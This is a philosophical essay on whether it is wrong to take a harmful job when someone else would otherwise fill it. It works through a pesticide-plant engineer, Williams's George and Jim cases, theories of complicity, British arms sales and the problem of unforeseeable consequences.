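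A consequentialist would probably also tell the engineer to report the figures, and might add that her example will encourage other whistleblowers. On the duty-based account, that is a welcome extra, because the villagers' claim would be just as strong if nobody heard what she had done.

### Three questions about side effects

Consequentialists have to follow the effects of a job through vacancies, wages and imitators. Deontologists can leave out most of these effects by asking whether an identifiable person has a claim against the worker, whether the worker could have foreseen the effect, and whether it came about through someone else's free choice. The table applies these three questions to the pesticide plant.

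| Effect | Who has a claim against the engineer? | Could she foresee it? | Does it depend on someone else's free choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts, and her run-off makes 10 villagers ill | The villagers | Yes | No |
| She refuses, and the next candidate's run-off makes 12 ill | Nobody, since their claim is against him | Yes | Yes |
| She accepts, and a classmate takes a similar job | Nobody, since any claim is against the classmate | Perhaps | Yes |
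| She refuses, and her replacement leaves a vacancy at a paint factory | Nobody | Hardly | Yes |

Only the 10 illnesses count, so she should refuse. She still has Ross's general duty to do good, and two more people will fall ill each year without her. But she doesn't have to help them by taking the job. She could warn the village, or tell the regulator what she saw at her interview.

Another person's free choice doesn't always relieve someone of responsibility for the result, because some jobs exist to guard against other people's choices. A plant's safety officer, for example, couldn't excuse herself by saying that the managers had chosen to release waste. People can also be responsible for wrongs that others commit with their help, which is called complicity.

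People can be "identifiable" without her knowing which of them will fall ill. It is enough that some people are clearly at risk, as Slavny (2025) says of negligence in general in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*. In 1928 the New York Court of Appeals decided a case about a victim whom nobody could have expected. Mrs Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform when an employee carelessly pushed a passenger onto a moving train. The passenger dropped a package of fireworks, which exploded and knocked over a heavy scale some distance away, and the scale fell on her. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the railway owed her no duty of care because the employee could not have foreseen any danger to her. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed".

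Critics have long objected that foreseeability is too vague for this. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) reports their argument that almost any consequence is foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on how one describes it. The engineer can foresee that someone will drink bad water but not that a cyclist from another country will fill a bottle with it on 3 May, even though both descriptions fit the same event.

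Slavny suggests a better answer. Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without putting up a fence, and it injures a paraglider blown in from miles away by a freak storm. If nobody ever goes near the quarry, Ali has done nothing wrong. But if hikers often pass through, he should have put up a fence for their sake, and Slavny argues that he wrongs the paraglider too, because his negligence caused the injury. Jed Lewinsohn, whose work Slavny discusses, reaches the same verdict for a different reason. He thinks a careless person owes a duty to everyone who actually enters the danger zone, for example by drinking from a contaminated source.

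On either view, the engineer wrongs the cyclist as well as the villagers. The test of foreseeability is therefore whether she could have expected this kind of harm to somebody. This test covers more victims than Cardozo would allow, but not the next candidate's victims, because his run-off still comes from his own decisions.

### When no victim is worse off

MacAskill's argument about replaceable workers challenges the idea that workers owe duties to particular people. If a villager would have fallen ill anyway because someone else would have done the same work, it is unclear what complaint he has against the worker who did it.

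MacAskill returns to Sophie, this time as a petrochemical engineer who gives most of her salary away. Carbon dioxide harms everyone in the world slightly, wherever it comes from. If Sophie's replacement would have emitted at least as much, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the recipients of her donations are better off. MacAskill says the world's worst-off people, if well informed, would all ask her to take it. He compares her to Jim, a character in a thought experiment by Bernard Williams who can save 19 prisoners by shooting one who would otherwise die with them. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably shoot.

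The argument depends on Sophie simply replacing another applicant. If each extra applicant instead adds a third of a post to the trade, her arrival probably increases emissions a little, leaving people who get nothing from her donations slightly worse off.

A financial trader makes some people worse off even under simple replacement. Suppose she speculates on wheat, which makes prices less stable and hurts the poor. Her replacement would trade in different commodities and so hurt different people. MacAskill says that if she does less harm overall than her replacement would, she is like the bystander who diverts the trolley. If she does as much harm or more, she is like the tactical bomber, and her donations have to do far more good than her trades do harm. He says it would not be right to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians.

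Neither comparison fits very well. The trolley is already rolling when the bystander arrives, whereas the other trader has not yet done anything, and any harm he would do depends on free choices that can only be predicted. The tactical bomber destroys the munitions factory by the same act that kills the civilians, but the trader's donations are separate from the trading that does harm, and she has to keep making them every year for decades. If she stops donating in her tenth year, the people she hurt in her first can't get their money back.

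### Wronging someone without making them worse off

The best reply to MacAskill is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man. His friend Hans would have taken his place, so Franz leaves the victim no worse off, but he certainly wrongs him. A nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity wrongs the neighbour even if she tells nobody and he never finds out. On Wallace's view, as Kumar explains it, we wrong a person by ignoring his claim, whatever then happens to him.

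This shows that a villager can have a complaint even if he would have fallen ill anyway, but not that the engineer should refuse the job. *Moreau on Discrimination and Wrong* holds that an act can wrong someone even when it is justified overall. The engineer might therefore be right to take the job and still owe the villagers an apology and compensation.

The villagers may also want her there. Suppose the village has 300 people and nobody knows who will fall ill, so each has a 4% chance of illness a year under the next candidate and about a 3.3% chance under her. If they understood this, each would have a selfish reason to ask her to accept, whereas Franz's victim never asked for him. Such a request would matter because people can waive their own claims.

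But MacAskill appeals to what people would agree to if asked, not to their actual agreement. A surgeon must ask a conscious patient before operating, even if any sensible patient would agree. The engineer can ask the villagers. If they tell her to take the job, I think the objection that she would wrong them loses most of its force. If they tell her to help them close the plant instead, she has learned something not reflected in the figures of 10 and 12. Sophie, however, can't ask everyone in the world about carbon dioxide.

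Wallace's version of the reply is also weak in the engineer's case. If wronging people means ignoring their claims, an engineer who takes the job for the villagers' sake hardly seems to wrong them. Wallace could answer that a claim should stop her, and that considering it sympathetically is not enough. But he calls claims presumptive constraints, so something can override them, and the wishes of the people who hold them seem most likely to do so.

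Some philosophers would accept MacAskill's argument only for certain jobs. Commenting on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post about careers in finance, Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that replaceability is no defence where the work itself violates rights, as a hit man's does, but may be one where the work only contributes to harm indirectly. Cholbi similarly rules out jobs that involve killing, cheating or seriously harming people, but admits that a precise criterion is hard to find. The blogger replied to Chappell with the case of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. The pesticide plant is also a borderline case, because nobody there means to hurt anyone, but poisoning a village's water looks much more like a violation of rights than trading in wheat does.

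### Schindler

MacAskill thinks anyone who objects to harmful jobs has to explain why Oskar Schindler acted well. Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army. He used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill adds that we would admire Schindler for staying even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number.

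An absolute ban on working for an evil organisation fails this test, but Ross's theory passes it fairly easily. Schindler had a strong duty not to supply the army, and the people its soldiers shot had a claim against him. But 1,200 lives were at stake, and Ross always allowed a great enough good to outweigh a prima facie duty.

The example supports Sophie less than MacAskill suggests. Schindler needed his factories to rescue people, because he was buying those people from the regime he supplied. Sophie could become an actuary instead and still donate, though somewhat less. An emergency in which only one harmful job will save 1,200 people is poor evidence about how to choose between a higher-paid job and a lower-paid one.

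### The executioner of Paris

Applbaum uses the case of Charles-Henri Sanson, who inherited the post of executioner in Paris, to ask whether a role can make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. According to The Paris Review, Sanson served both Louis XVI and the republic that overthrew him. MPR News' *What decapitation tells us about human nature* (2014) reports that he carried out almost 3,000 executions in more than 40 years. He often beheaded people who had recently been giving him orders.

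Applbaum's *Professional Detachment* (1995) constructs the best defence the executioner Sanson could have given. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 26: Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, present it as a debate with a critic called Mercier, who accuses Sanson of killing for money. Sanson answers that soldiers and doctors take money too, and that the rule of law requires an executioner to leave verdicts to the courts. Mercier says the law may require executions but doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. Sanson replies that it is incoherent to approve of the death penalty and condemn the man who carries it out on your behalf.

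Mercier then objects that Sanson kills for whoever is in power. Sanson replies by pointing to a second-order effect. If people stop trusting the state to punish criminals, mobs will do it instead, so his obedience prevents more killing than it causes. For the same reason, he will execute an innocent person whom an authorised court has condemned. He agrees that he must judge whether the role is worthy, but not each act within it. If he killed only those he personally thought guilty, he says, he would be a hired assassin.

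This is a serious argument for a role in a tolerably just state, where a judge who ignored every law she disliked would do a lot of damage. It is much weaker for a role in the Terror, when the courts were a large part of the danger. Sanson says he would resign if the state became so unstable that his work no longer kept order, but the Terror seems to have already met that condition.

Applbaum concludes that institutions "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions". He imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and poisons their neighbours for personal gain. In Roland, everyone hires a professional to do the same things for them and works as a professional for somebody else. The harms are identical, but the people of Roland are proud of being dutiful. Applbaum also warns against confusing what an institution may allow with what a person in it may do. Even if a city is right to let a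 pesticide plant operate, it does not follow that the plant's engineer is right to open the valve.

Applbaum separates several excuses that people often confuse. "If I don't do it, someone else will" is often true but justifies little. "Someone else will do it even more viciously" would justify much more, but he thinks it doesn't hold for the professional practices he examines. Similarly, he accepts that the claim that nobody is worse off on balance could sometimes justify violating a person, if she could reasonably accept the reason for it, but he thinks professions seldom meet this condition. His disagreement with MacAskill is therefore partly about how often real jobs leave nobody worse off. Applbaum would want the engineer to prove her claim that the next candidate would cause 12 illnesses.

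He doesn't expect to persuade everyone. He concedes that if straightforward consequentialism is correct, there is no deep objection to a profession whose benefits at least equal its burdens.

### Harms that leave no claimant

The duty-based account works best when a worker can identify the people she might wrong. Carbon emissions are much harder for it to handle. Sophie's work would affect billions of people, most of them imperceptibly and many of them not yet born, so it is hard to say which of them could claim that she, in particular, had wronged them.

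Wallace thinks we owe it to future people not to leave them a planet hostile to human life. He could treat emissions as he treats global poverty. According to Kumar, he holds that each poor person has a claim against each affluent person, but only a claim that the affluent person contribute her fair share to a collective effort. Similarly, everyone might have a claim that Sophie emit no more than her fair share. But it is unclear what a fair share is for someone who produces fuel that other people choose to burn.

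Kumar finds it implausible that a rich person who gives nothing wrongs every poor person in the world. He suggests that an act can be wrong because no one could justify it to the people it affects, even if it wrongs none of them in particular. In his example, a woman could take a safe drug for six months before conceiving to avoid a risk that her child will have serious impairments. If she conceives at once instead, she has a child who would not have existed had she waited, so it is hard to see how she wrongs that child. Emissions raise the same difficulty, since large changes in how people live and travel also change who has children and when.

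Kumar's suggestion lets a deontologist criticise Sophie, but it loses much of the appeal of directed duties, which is that someone in particular can demand an explanation, resent a refusal and forgive. Thompson and de Kenessey both mention recycling as a duty that we may owe to nobody in particular, and nobody is in a position to forgive a person who doesn't recycle. Ross thought that people who take part in an unjust economic system and assent to it have a duty of reparation as well as a duty of justice, even though they didn't create it. That would give Sophie a reason to work against the harm, but not a way to tell how much she owes or whether she has to leave the industry.

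The three questions make matters worse. Nobody can identify a person whom Sophie's own emissions will harm, and most of the damage results from motorists and airlines freely choosing to burn the fuel. So a deontologist who relies on these questions will tell the engineer to turn down a plant that makes ten people ill a year, but may not object to Sophie joining an industry that harms millions.

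## Answering for what other people do

Motorists and airlines freely choose to burn the fuel that Sophie helps to produce, and the next candidate would freely choose to open the valve at the pesticide plant. Consequentialists and deontologists disagree most sharply about whether a worker is responsible for choices like these. Consequentialists count them like any other result of what she does. Deontologists usually leave them out, but almost all of them would hold a getaway driver partly responsible for a robbery.

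### George and Jim

In Bernard Williams's example, George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health rules out many jobs. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

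In his half of the book he wrote with Smart, Williams pairs George's case with that of Jim, who wanders into the square of a small South American town on a botanical expedition. Soldiers have tied up twenty villagers and are about to shoot them as a warning to anyone who might protest the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

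Williams thinks that a utilitarian has to tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and find both answers obvious, even after counting more remote effects such as George's guilt. Utilitarians are committed to negative responsibility, the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it.

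Negative responsibility follows from caring only about what the world contains. If twenty deaths are worse than one, it makes no further difference whether Jim or Pedro fires the gun. Williams sees this as an extreme form of impartiality. Many moral outlooks hold that a harm to me matters no more than the same harm to someone else, and consequentialists add that it matters no more if I cause it than if someone else does. Williams suspects that this high-mindedness is part of consequentialism's appeal.

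Williams accepts that Jim would be responsible in some sense for the twenty deaths, since they would not have happened if he had agreed. But Jim's refusal wouldn't make Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. A utilitarian treats Pedro as a means by which Jim affects the world, even though Pedro has intentions of his own.

Williams relies here on the distinction between my projects and somebody else's, rather than the distinction between doing and allowing harm. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing has great moral significance but is too unclear to rely on heavily in very difficult cases.

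### The integrity objection

Williams counts anything from wanting dinner to hating injustice as a project. Some projects are commitments, which a person takes so seriously that they are part of what his life is about. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one. A utilitarian adds the satisfaction George gets from it to everyone else's and tells him to act on the total. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates his actions from the convictions they ought to come from.

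What George ought to do then depends on how zealous his rival is. On a consequentialist calculation, he should spend his working life on the weapons he opposes because his rival is zealous, whereas he might be right to refuse if the rival were lazy. The engineer is in the same position, since what she ought to do changes whenever the company's second choice changes.

A utilitarian may tell Jim that refusing would be squeamish and self-indulgent. Williams admits that this charge is powerful but thinks it proves very little. It works only if Jim already regards his horror at shooting someone as an unpleasant feeling, like seasickness. If the horror expresses his judgement that shooting would be wrong, he needs to ask whether that judgement is right, and calling him squeamish doesn't help him answer.

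Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George and probably right about Jim. In Jim's case, he objects that the utilitarian reaches the answer too easily, by comparing one death with twenty. He asks why the difference between my killing someone and somebody else doing it seems to matter less for Jim than for George. Perhaps we object to killing people partly because we object to their being killed. It may also matter that the twenty villagers are standing there, while the victims of George's research are hypothetical and far away.

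The length of the task seems important too. Jim's one terrible act would take a minute, whereas George would have to do research he hates every working day. The engineer's case is between the two, because her villagers are real and live nearby, like Jim's, but her job could last for decades, like George's.

Critics have complained that such examples are too thin to prove anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes Williams's later admission that they are "extremely schematic". He still thought they exposed theories that make no room for anyone's actual experience, and he called such theories frivolous or stupid.

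### Clean hands and Engels

According to Pomona College, Jonathan Glover discussed the integrity objection as the Solzhenitsyn principle. The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a simple, courageous man takes no part in a lie. The lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Since Glover excuses acts that really make no difference, he can't treat the principle as an independent reason to refuse to take part.

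A consequentialist would be suspicious of the principle because George's refusal may keep him innocent but does nothing for the people the weapons kill, and a rival who works faster may cause more deaths. Solzhenitsyn's own example is more favourable to the principle, because one person's public refusal to repeat a lie makes it easier for others to refuse. George's defenders can answer that he may refuse simply because he doesn't want to make nerve gas, without any thought of his own innocence.

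MacAskill takes integrity seriously but doubts that it favours refusing the job. His example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for almost 20 years at his family's cotton firm in Manchester and used the money to support Karl Marx. Engels hated the work, and the firm was the sort of business he condemned. But he did it for the cause he cared about most, so it seems odd to say that he lacked integrity. If George cares most about the world having fewer chemical weapons, he too might keep his integrity by taking the job.

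The comparison fits Sophie better than George. Like Engels, she would work mainly for the money and spend it on something she believes in. George would do work he opposes, and his only consolation would be doing it more slowly than someone else would.

MacAskill also points out that commitments can be mistaken. A man who has built his life around a family feud would have to give up part of himself to end it, and he should end it anyway. So George's deep commitment isn't enough to show that he should act on it. This is right, but critics of George still have to show that his commitment is a mistake. If their only evidence is that refusing leads to a worse total outcome, they have assumed that the total outcome determines what he should do, which is what Williams denies.

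### Can a consequentialist be committed to anything?

In 1984, Peter Railton argued that consequentialists needn't think in the way Williams describes. He defended what he called objective consequentialism, which is a standard for judging acts rather than a method for making decisions. An objective consequentialist can love her husband or devote herself to a cause without calculating the benefits, so long as she would change her ways if they were doing serious harm. She may well do more good this way than by constantly reconsidering how she lives.

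Railton's reply lets a consequentialist admire George for being unable to bring himself to make weapons, since the world is better with such people in it. But if the rival would do more harm, she still has to say that George was wrong to refuse.

The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh thinks that Williams's real objection to utilitarianism is psychological. Someone with a commitment won't normally even consider some options. She doesn't regard her commitment as just one project among everybody's, or as something to drop whenever the utilitarian calculation requires it. But anyone who accepts utilitarianism has to regard every project that way, including her own, so utilitarians can't have commitments.

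Venkatesh doubts that utilitarians can escape the objection by advising people not to accept utilitarianism. He thinks they would do better to admit the conflict and argue that their way of thinking is right. They can also answer part of the objection by counting what George would lose. His commitment affects how he votes, which marches he joins and what he tells his friends, perhaps for decades. If taking the job would end all that, the job has to do enough good to make up for the loss. Even Williams didn't ask for a commitment so fanatical that it would survive every possible threat.

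Marshall's master's thesis, *The Meaning of Integrity* (2025), gives the objection a narrower reading and argues against Samuel Scheffler's influential view that Williams was saying impartial morality demands too much. Scheffler's remedy was to permit people to give extra weight to their own projects and relationships. Marshall replies that this view can't explain Williams's examples, where people's integrity suffers even though nobody is stopping them from pursuing their private desires; Jim, for example, can go back to his plants afterwards, whatever he decides.

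On Marshall's reading, integrity is the ordinary condition of having lasting motives of one's own and deliberating from them, not a virtue that some people have more of than others. Commitments are a person's own judgements about right and wrong, and impartial theories go wrong by requiring her to deliberate as if those judgements mattered only as much as they do from an impartial standpoint. Marshall also rejects Sophie Grace Chappell's reading that Williams thinks there can be no reason to obey an impartial morality. There may be such reasons, but they don't entitle anyone to ignore other reasons.

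This makes it rational for Jim to shoot and still have misgivings, much as Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction. It also makes the objection less useful to someone deciding whether to take a job. George may take his horror of the work seriously, but the objection doesn't settle whether he should accept. A chemist who was just as deeply committed to building the weapons could also take that commitment seriously.

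### Taking part without making a difference

George would answer for his own research and perhaps for his rival's. Most people at a weapons laboratory have hundreds of colleagues and need to know whether they answer for what those colleagues do. Complicity requires knowingly taking part in a wrong or contributing to it, and it is hard to see how anyone contributes to a wrong that would have happened in just the same way without them.

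*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by the philosopher and legal scholar Christopher Kutz, describes two assumptions that most of us learn as children: a person is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. Kutz's main counterexample is the bombing of Dresden. In February 1945, hundreds of British and American bombers set the city on fire and killed about 25,000 people. If one plane had turned back, the firestorm would have been just as deadly. On these assumptions, each airman can therefore excuse himself, and hardly anyone is accountable for the deaths.

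In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010, first published in 2000) rejects both assumptions. He argues that because each airman intended to play his part in the raid, it is something he did together with the others. Each is therefore accountable in some form for the whole raid, not just for an equal share of the deaths, whether or not his own bombs changed anything.

An airman who has to answer for a raid may have an excuse, and so may not deserve full blame for it. In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, Kutz (2025) returns to the question of whether soldiers have a moral excuse for the violence their states order, which has been central to debates about war since Vietnam.

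We seem to need a principle like Kutz's to assign blame for some wrongs. Lawson's (2013) example in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* is genocide, which seems to be a different wrong from the separate murders that make it up. No individual murderer is guilty of the whole genocide, so it is unclear how to blame individuals for it. Lawson thinks Kutz's principle is an attractive starting point but needs expanding.

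The principle is hard to apply to jobs because people who share a workplace may not share an intention. A navigator over Dresden meant to help bomb the city, but a cook at his airbase may only have meant to make breakfast. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, suggests looking at the worker's professional role instead of her intentions. A worker may be complicit because her role depends on the principles of the organisation she works for. A bomb-aimer's job makes no sense without bombing, whereas the cook could do the same job in a school. By this test, a worker can be complicit even if she only means to earn her salary.

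### Gardner's accomplices

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, starts from Solzhenitsyn's remark and finds it puzzling. If a wrong comes into the world through me, I must have helped to cause it. Gardner argues that accomplices always contribute causally to the wrong, and that they differ from principals, who commit the wrong themselves, because their contribution passes through what a principal does.

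Each of us answers directly for our own acts, and for other people's only so far as we contribute to them. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child, while a parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child may be an accomplice to the killing but does not kill her. Gardner thinks strict consequentialists overlook this difference.

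Gardner nevertheless agrees with consequentialists about a good deal. In his version of Jim's case, kidnappers will have fifty planes flown into fifty skyscrapers unless Jim flies one plane into one skyscraper. Gardner thinks Jim should do it. He says that wrongdoing by anyone is everyone's concern, and that a person who fails to prevent a wrong can be an accomplice to it. But most of us are better placed to prevent our own wrongs than other people's, so we usually do best to concentrate on our own.

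Suppose I lend a burglar some tools, and she uses them to get into a house she would have broken into anyway. Gardner still counts me as an accomplice, because my tools contributed to the break-in. If she had left them in her bag, I would only have tried to help. So Gardner and Kutz may not disagree much about most of the airmen at Dresden, whose bombs did start fires. They would disagree about an airman whose bombs failed to drop and whose presence had no other effect. Kutz can hold him accountable for the raid, whereas for Gardner he only tried to contribute to it.

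Gardner then turns to the arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. The dealer is right that his sale replaces a competitor's, but his own sale is still a wrong he has to justify, and preventing the competitor's sale doesn't automatically cancel it. He can use that prevention as a justification only if it was his reason for selling, and most arms dealers have other reasons.

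The engineer can use Gardner's standard to test herself. She says she is taking the job because the next candidate would make 12 people ill. She can ask whether she would withdraw if she learned that he would make only eight ill. If she would still want the job, then by Gardner's standard she can't justify taking it by pointing to the 12 illnesses.

A consequentialist will object, correctly, that ten people fall ill whatever the engineer's reasons are, so someone who cares only about the villagers should want even a greedy engineer if she pollutes less. But the test is useful to a consequentialist too, because an engineer whose real reason is the salary has little incentive to check her forecast or to keep her promises about the run-off once she has the job.

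### The process engineer and the canteen cook

Kutz and Gardner explain who has to answer for a wrong, but an employee also needs to know how much blame she deserves. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame depend on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own part, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of reading notes, gives the framework as an equation:

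blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A person's responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrongdoing depends partly on whether she acted voluntarily and knew that she was contributing. If robbers force a bank teller to hand over the money, the teller is complicit in the robbery but bears no responsibility or blame.

A later summary by Lepora and Goodin, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), separates complicity from full cooperation. If the engineer and her manager decide together to release the waste, they are co-principals and both bear full responsibility. In another case, the manager alone decides what goes into the river, while the engineer runs the process that produces the waste and the canteen cook makes lunch for both of them.

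The numbers below are invented. The badness of the pollution is 10 in every row, and the other three factors vary with the worker.

| Worker | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who has seen the measurements | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Engineer whose children the manager has threatened | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cook who has heard rumours | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
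| Cook who has seen the measurements | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Cook who has seen them and, like the manager, wants the villagers driven out | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.89 |

In the ordinary case, the engineer deserves 150 times as much blame as the cook. Part of the gap comes from what they know, but most comes from what they do. *On complicity and compromise* grades contributions by how proximate, reversible and frequent they are. The engineer works one step away from the drain every day, and nobody can undo an illness she helped cause. The cook's lunches help the plant only by keeping the staff fed, and they would bring sandwiches if she weren't there.

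The last row is harder to accept. It assigns a cook who hopes the villagers will leave 21 times as much blame as one who merely knows about the pollution, though both serve the same lunch. She may well be a worse person, but it is strange to blame her so much for a crime to which she contributes almost nothing. This happens because the second half of the equation leaves out both her contribution and the badness of the wrong. Sharing the manager's purpose could add just as much blame if he were only fiddling his expenses. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful for people working out their options.

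How one measures a contribution also matters. If the engineer's contribution were the difference she makes, it would be negative under simple replacement, since two more people would fall ill without her. The figure of 0.5 describes what her work does in the process that actually makes people ill. So she can be seriously complicit and still do more good by staying. Lepora and Goodin accept this possibility because they think contributing to a wrong can be wrong in itself and yet be the right thing to do.

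### "They could buy it from the US"

Arms sales are a good test of these accounts because sellers often use the replacement excuse. In 2014, police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the gas's British origin "a rather immaterial point", saying the police could buy tear gas from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument.

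The exporter probably wanted money and had no interest in joining a crackdown, so Kutz's principle applies to it less easily than to a bomber crew. Gardner would ask whether the police used the gas, which they did. Lepora and Goodin require only that a seller knowingly contribute, even without joining in or sharing the buyer's purpose.

Deontologists have another reason to reject the excuse. Victor Tadros imagines that the captain intends to kill only one villager, and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager dies either way, but it would surely be wrong for Jim to kill him for sweets. But Christensen sees an important difference between Jim and many arms exporters. Jim would have to kill the man to get the jellybeans, whereas an exporter profits even if rebels blow up the weapons on delivery. He suggests that deontologists should object instead to exporters treating other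 people's vulnerability as a chance to make money. This objection doesn't apply to funeral directors, who also profit from misfortune but do so by making it easier to bear.

Christensen tries to answer the excuse mainly on consequentialist grounds. One problem with the excuse is that a seller needs to know a great deal before it can say that a sale makes no difference. Other suppliers may offer smaller quantities or later delivery, or their governments may refuse a licence. If Britain sells more cheaply, the regime can buy more weapons with the money it saves. In 2015, the British government licensed a company to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Because it set no limit, the government could hardly know that the sales would change nothing.

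Christensen adds that buyers usually have a reason to prefer one supplier, such as price or quality, so we should presume that a sale makes a difference until someone shows otherwise. The same presumption seems fair for jobs. A company that prefers the engineer to the next candidate probably expects her to do the work better, and if the work is harmful, doing it better may mean doing more harm.

Christensen thinks an arms sale can do harm even if the weapons themselves make no difference. People whom a regime oppresses may reasonably see the sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. He calls the hurt this causes an expressed harm. Each offer to sell adds to this harm, even when one country's sale would only replace another's. If five governments invite a dictator's officials to arms fairs, his victims suffer five insults, even though he buys from only one of them.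 Britain has invited representatives of Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to the arms fair that London hosts every two years.

This argument is ingenious, but it makes the objection to selling tear gas rather weak. A modest benefit elsewhere could outweigh an insult, and a seller could avoid giving offence by keeping its offers secret. Christensen grants that expressed harms aren't decisive, but replies that there are strong separate reasons for an open arms trade, such as exposing corruption. The argument applies poorly to employment, because villagers rarely learn who has applied to work at the plant.

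### Keeping out a worse supplier

Some politicians go further and claim that their country's arms sales reduce harm. During the civil war in Yemen, Britain supplied weapons to Saudi Arabia, which led a coalition that bombed homes, markets, schools and hospitals. According to a United Nations report of September 2020, the fighting had directly killed at least 7,825 civilians, more than 2,000 of them children. Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, argued in 2019 that Britain would lose its influence over Saudi leaders if it stopped the sales, and that the people of Yemen would suffer most.

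As Christensen explains in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, this argument for British arms sales works only if Britain restrains the Saudis more than another supplier would, since Saudi Arabia would probably buy elsewhere if Britain withdrew. Britain's dilemma is like George's, except that Britain wants the contract.

Christensen gives an example in which such an argument works. A terrorist is running towards a crowded market. Chris could shoot him, but the available guns are so inaccurate that shooting would do more harm than good. Anne knows that Chris will shoot anyway with whatever gun he gets. If she doesn't throw him hers, Ben will throw him a less accurate one. She throws him hers because everyone in the crowd will be safer than if he used Ben's, even though she is contributing to an unjustified shooting.

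In Britain's case, unlike Anne's, nobody knows who the replacement would be. If it might be a country that would restrain the Saudis quite strictly, Britain has to achieve more before it can be confident that it hasn't made things worse. Britain's sales also have harmful effects that Anne's throw doesn't. They show other violent governments that business will continue whatever they do, and they weaken the Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain has ratified. By selling, Britain also gives up the chance to persuade other suppliers to stop, or to obstruct them. For instance, British, German, Italian and Spanish companies jointly produce the Eurofighter Typhoon, and when Germany stopped its arms sales to Saudi Arabia, British politicians complained that BAE Systems couldn't fulfil its contracts.

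But Christensen finds little sign that British influence did any good, since the Saudis went on fighting a vicious war. He concludes that the argument doesn't justify the sales, though a similar argument might succeed elsewhere. His objections also show that a consequentialist can say a lot against the replacement excuse without giving up negative responsibility. Britain has to answer for what the other supplier would do, but also for what the Saudis do with cheaper weapons and for what other governments learn from its example.

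Christensen adds that influence brings duties. A country that can rescue people without unreasonable sacrifice must do so, and if selling weapons really gives Britain more power to protect Yemeni civilians, it must use that power up to the same limit. Doing slightly better than the next supplier isn't enough. The same reasoning applies to George, who would have chances in the laboratory to delay the most dangerous projects, and to an engineer who takes the plant job to spare two villagers a year. If she never asks for a filter, she is failing to act on her best reason for being there.

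## Effects nobody can foresee

An engineer who joins the plant can find out within a few years whether her run-off makes fewer people ill and whether the company will pay for a filter. But her drive to work each morning also delays other drivers by a few seconds, and now and then one of them will conceive a child that night. A delay of a few seconds almost always means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and the child's descendants do then happens partly because of her commute.

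Philosophers call an act identity-affecting if it changes which people ever exist. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses road accidents to show how much harm such acts lead to. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand kill someone. At those rates, every hundred drivers who exist because of the engineer's commute will have about one fatal crash between them. The commute also prevents the crashes of the people who would have existed instead, and nobody can say which group would have done more damage.

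Consequentialists have to deal with unforeseeable effects because they count all consequences, and deontologists have to because many of these effects are harms that the engineer has arguably caused.

### Lenman's argument

In 2000, James Lenman used unforeseeable effects to argue against consequentialism. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argued that many of the most important acts plainly change who will exist, and that a great many trivial acts help bring such acts about. The foreseeable consequences of an act are therefore "a drop in the ocean". If all of an act's consequences determine whether it is right, we seem to have no idea which acts are right.

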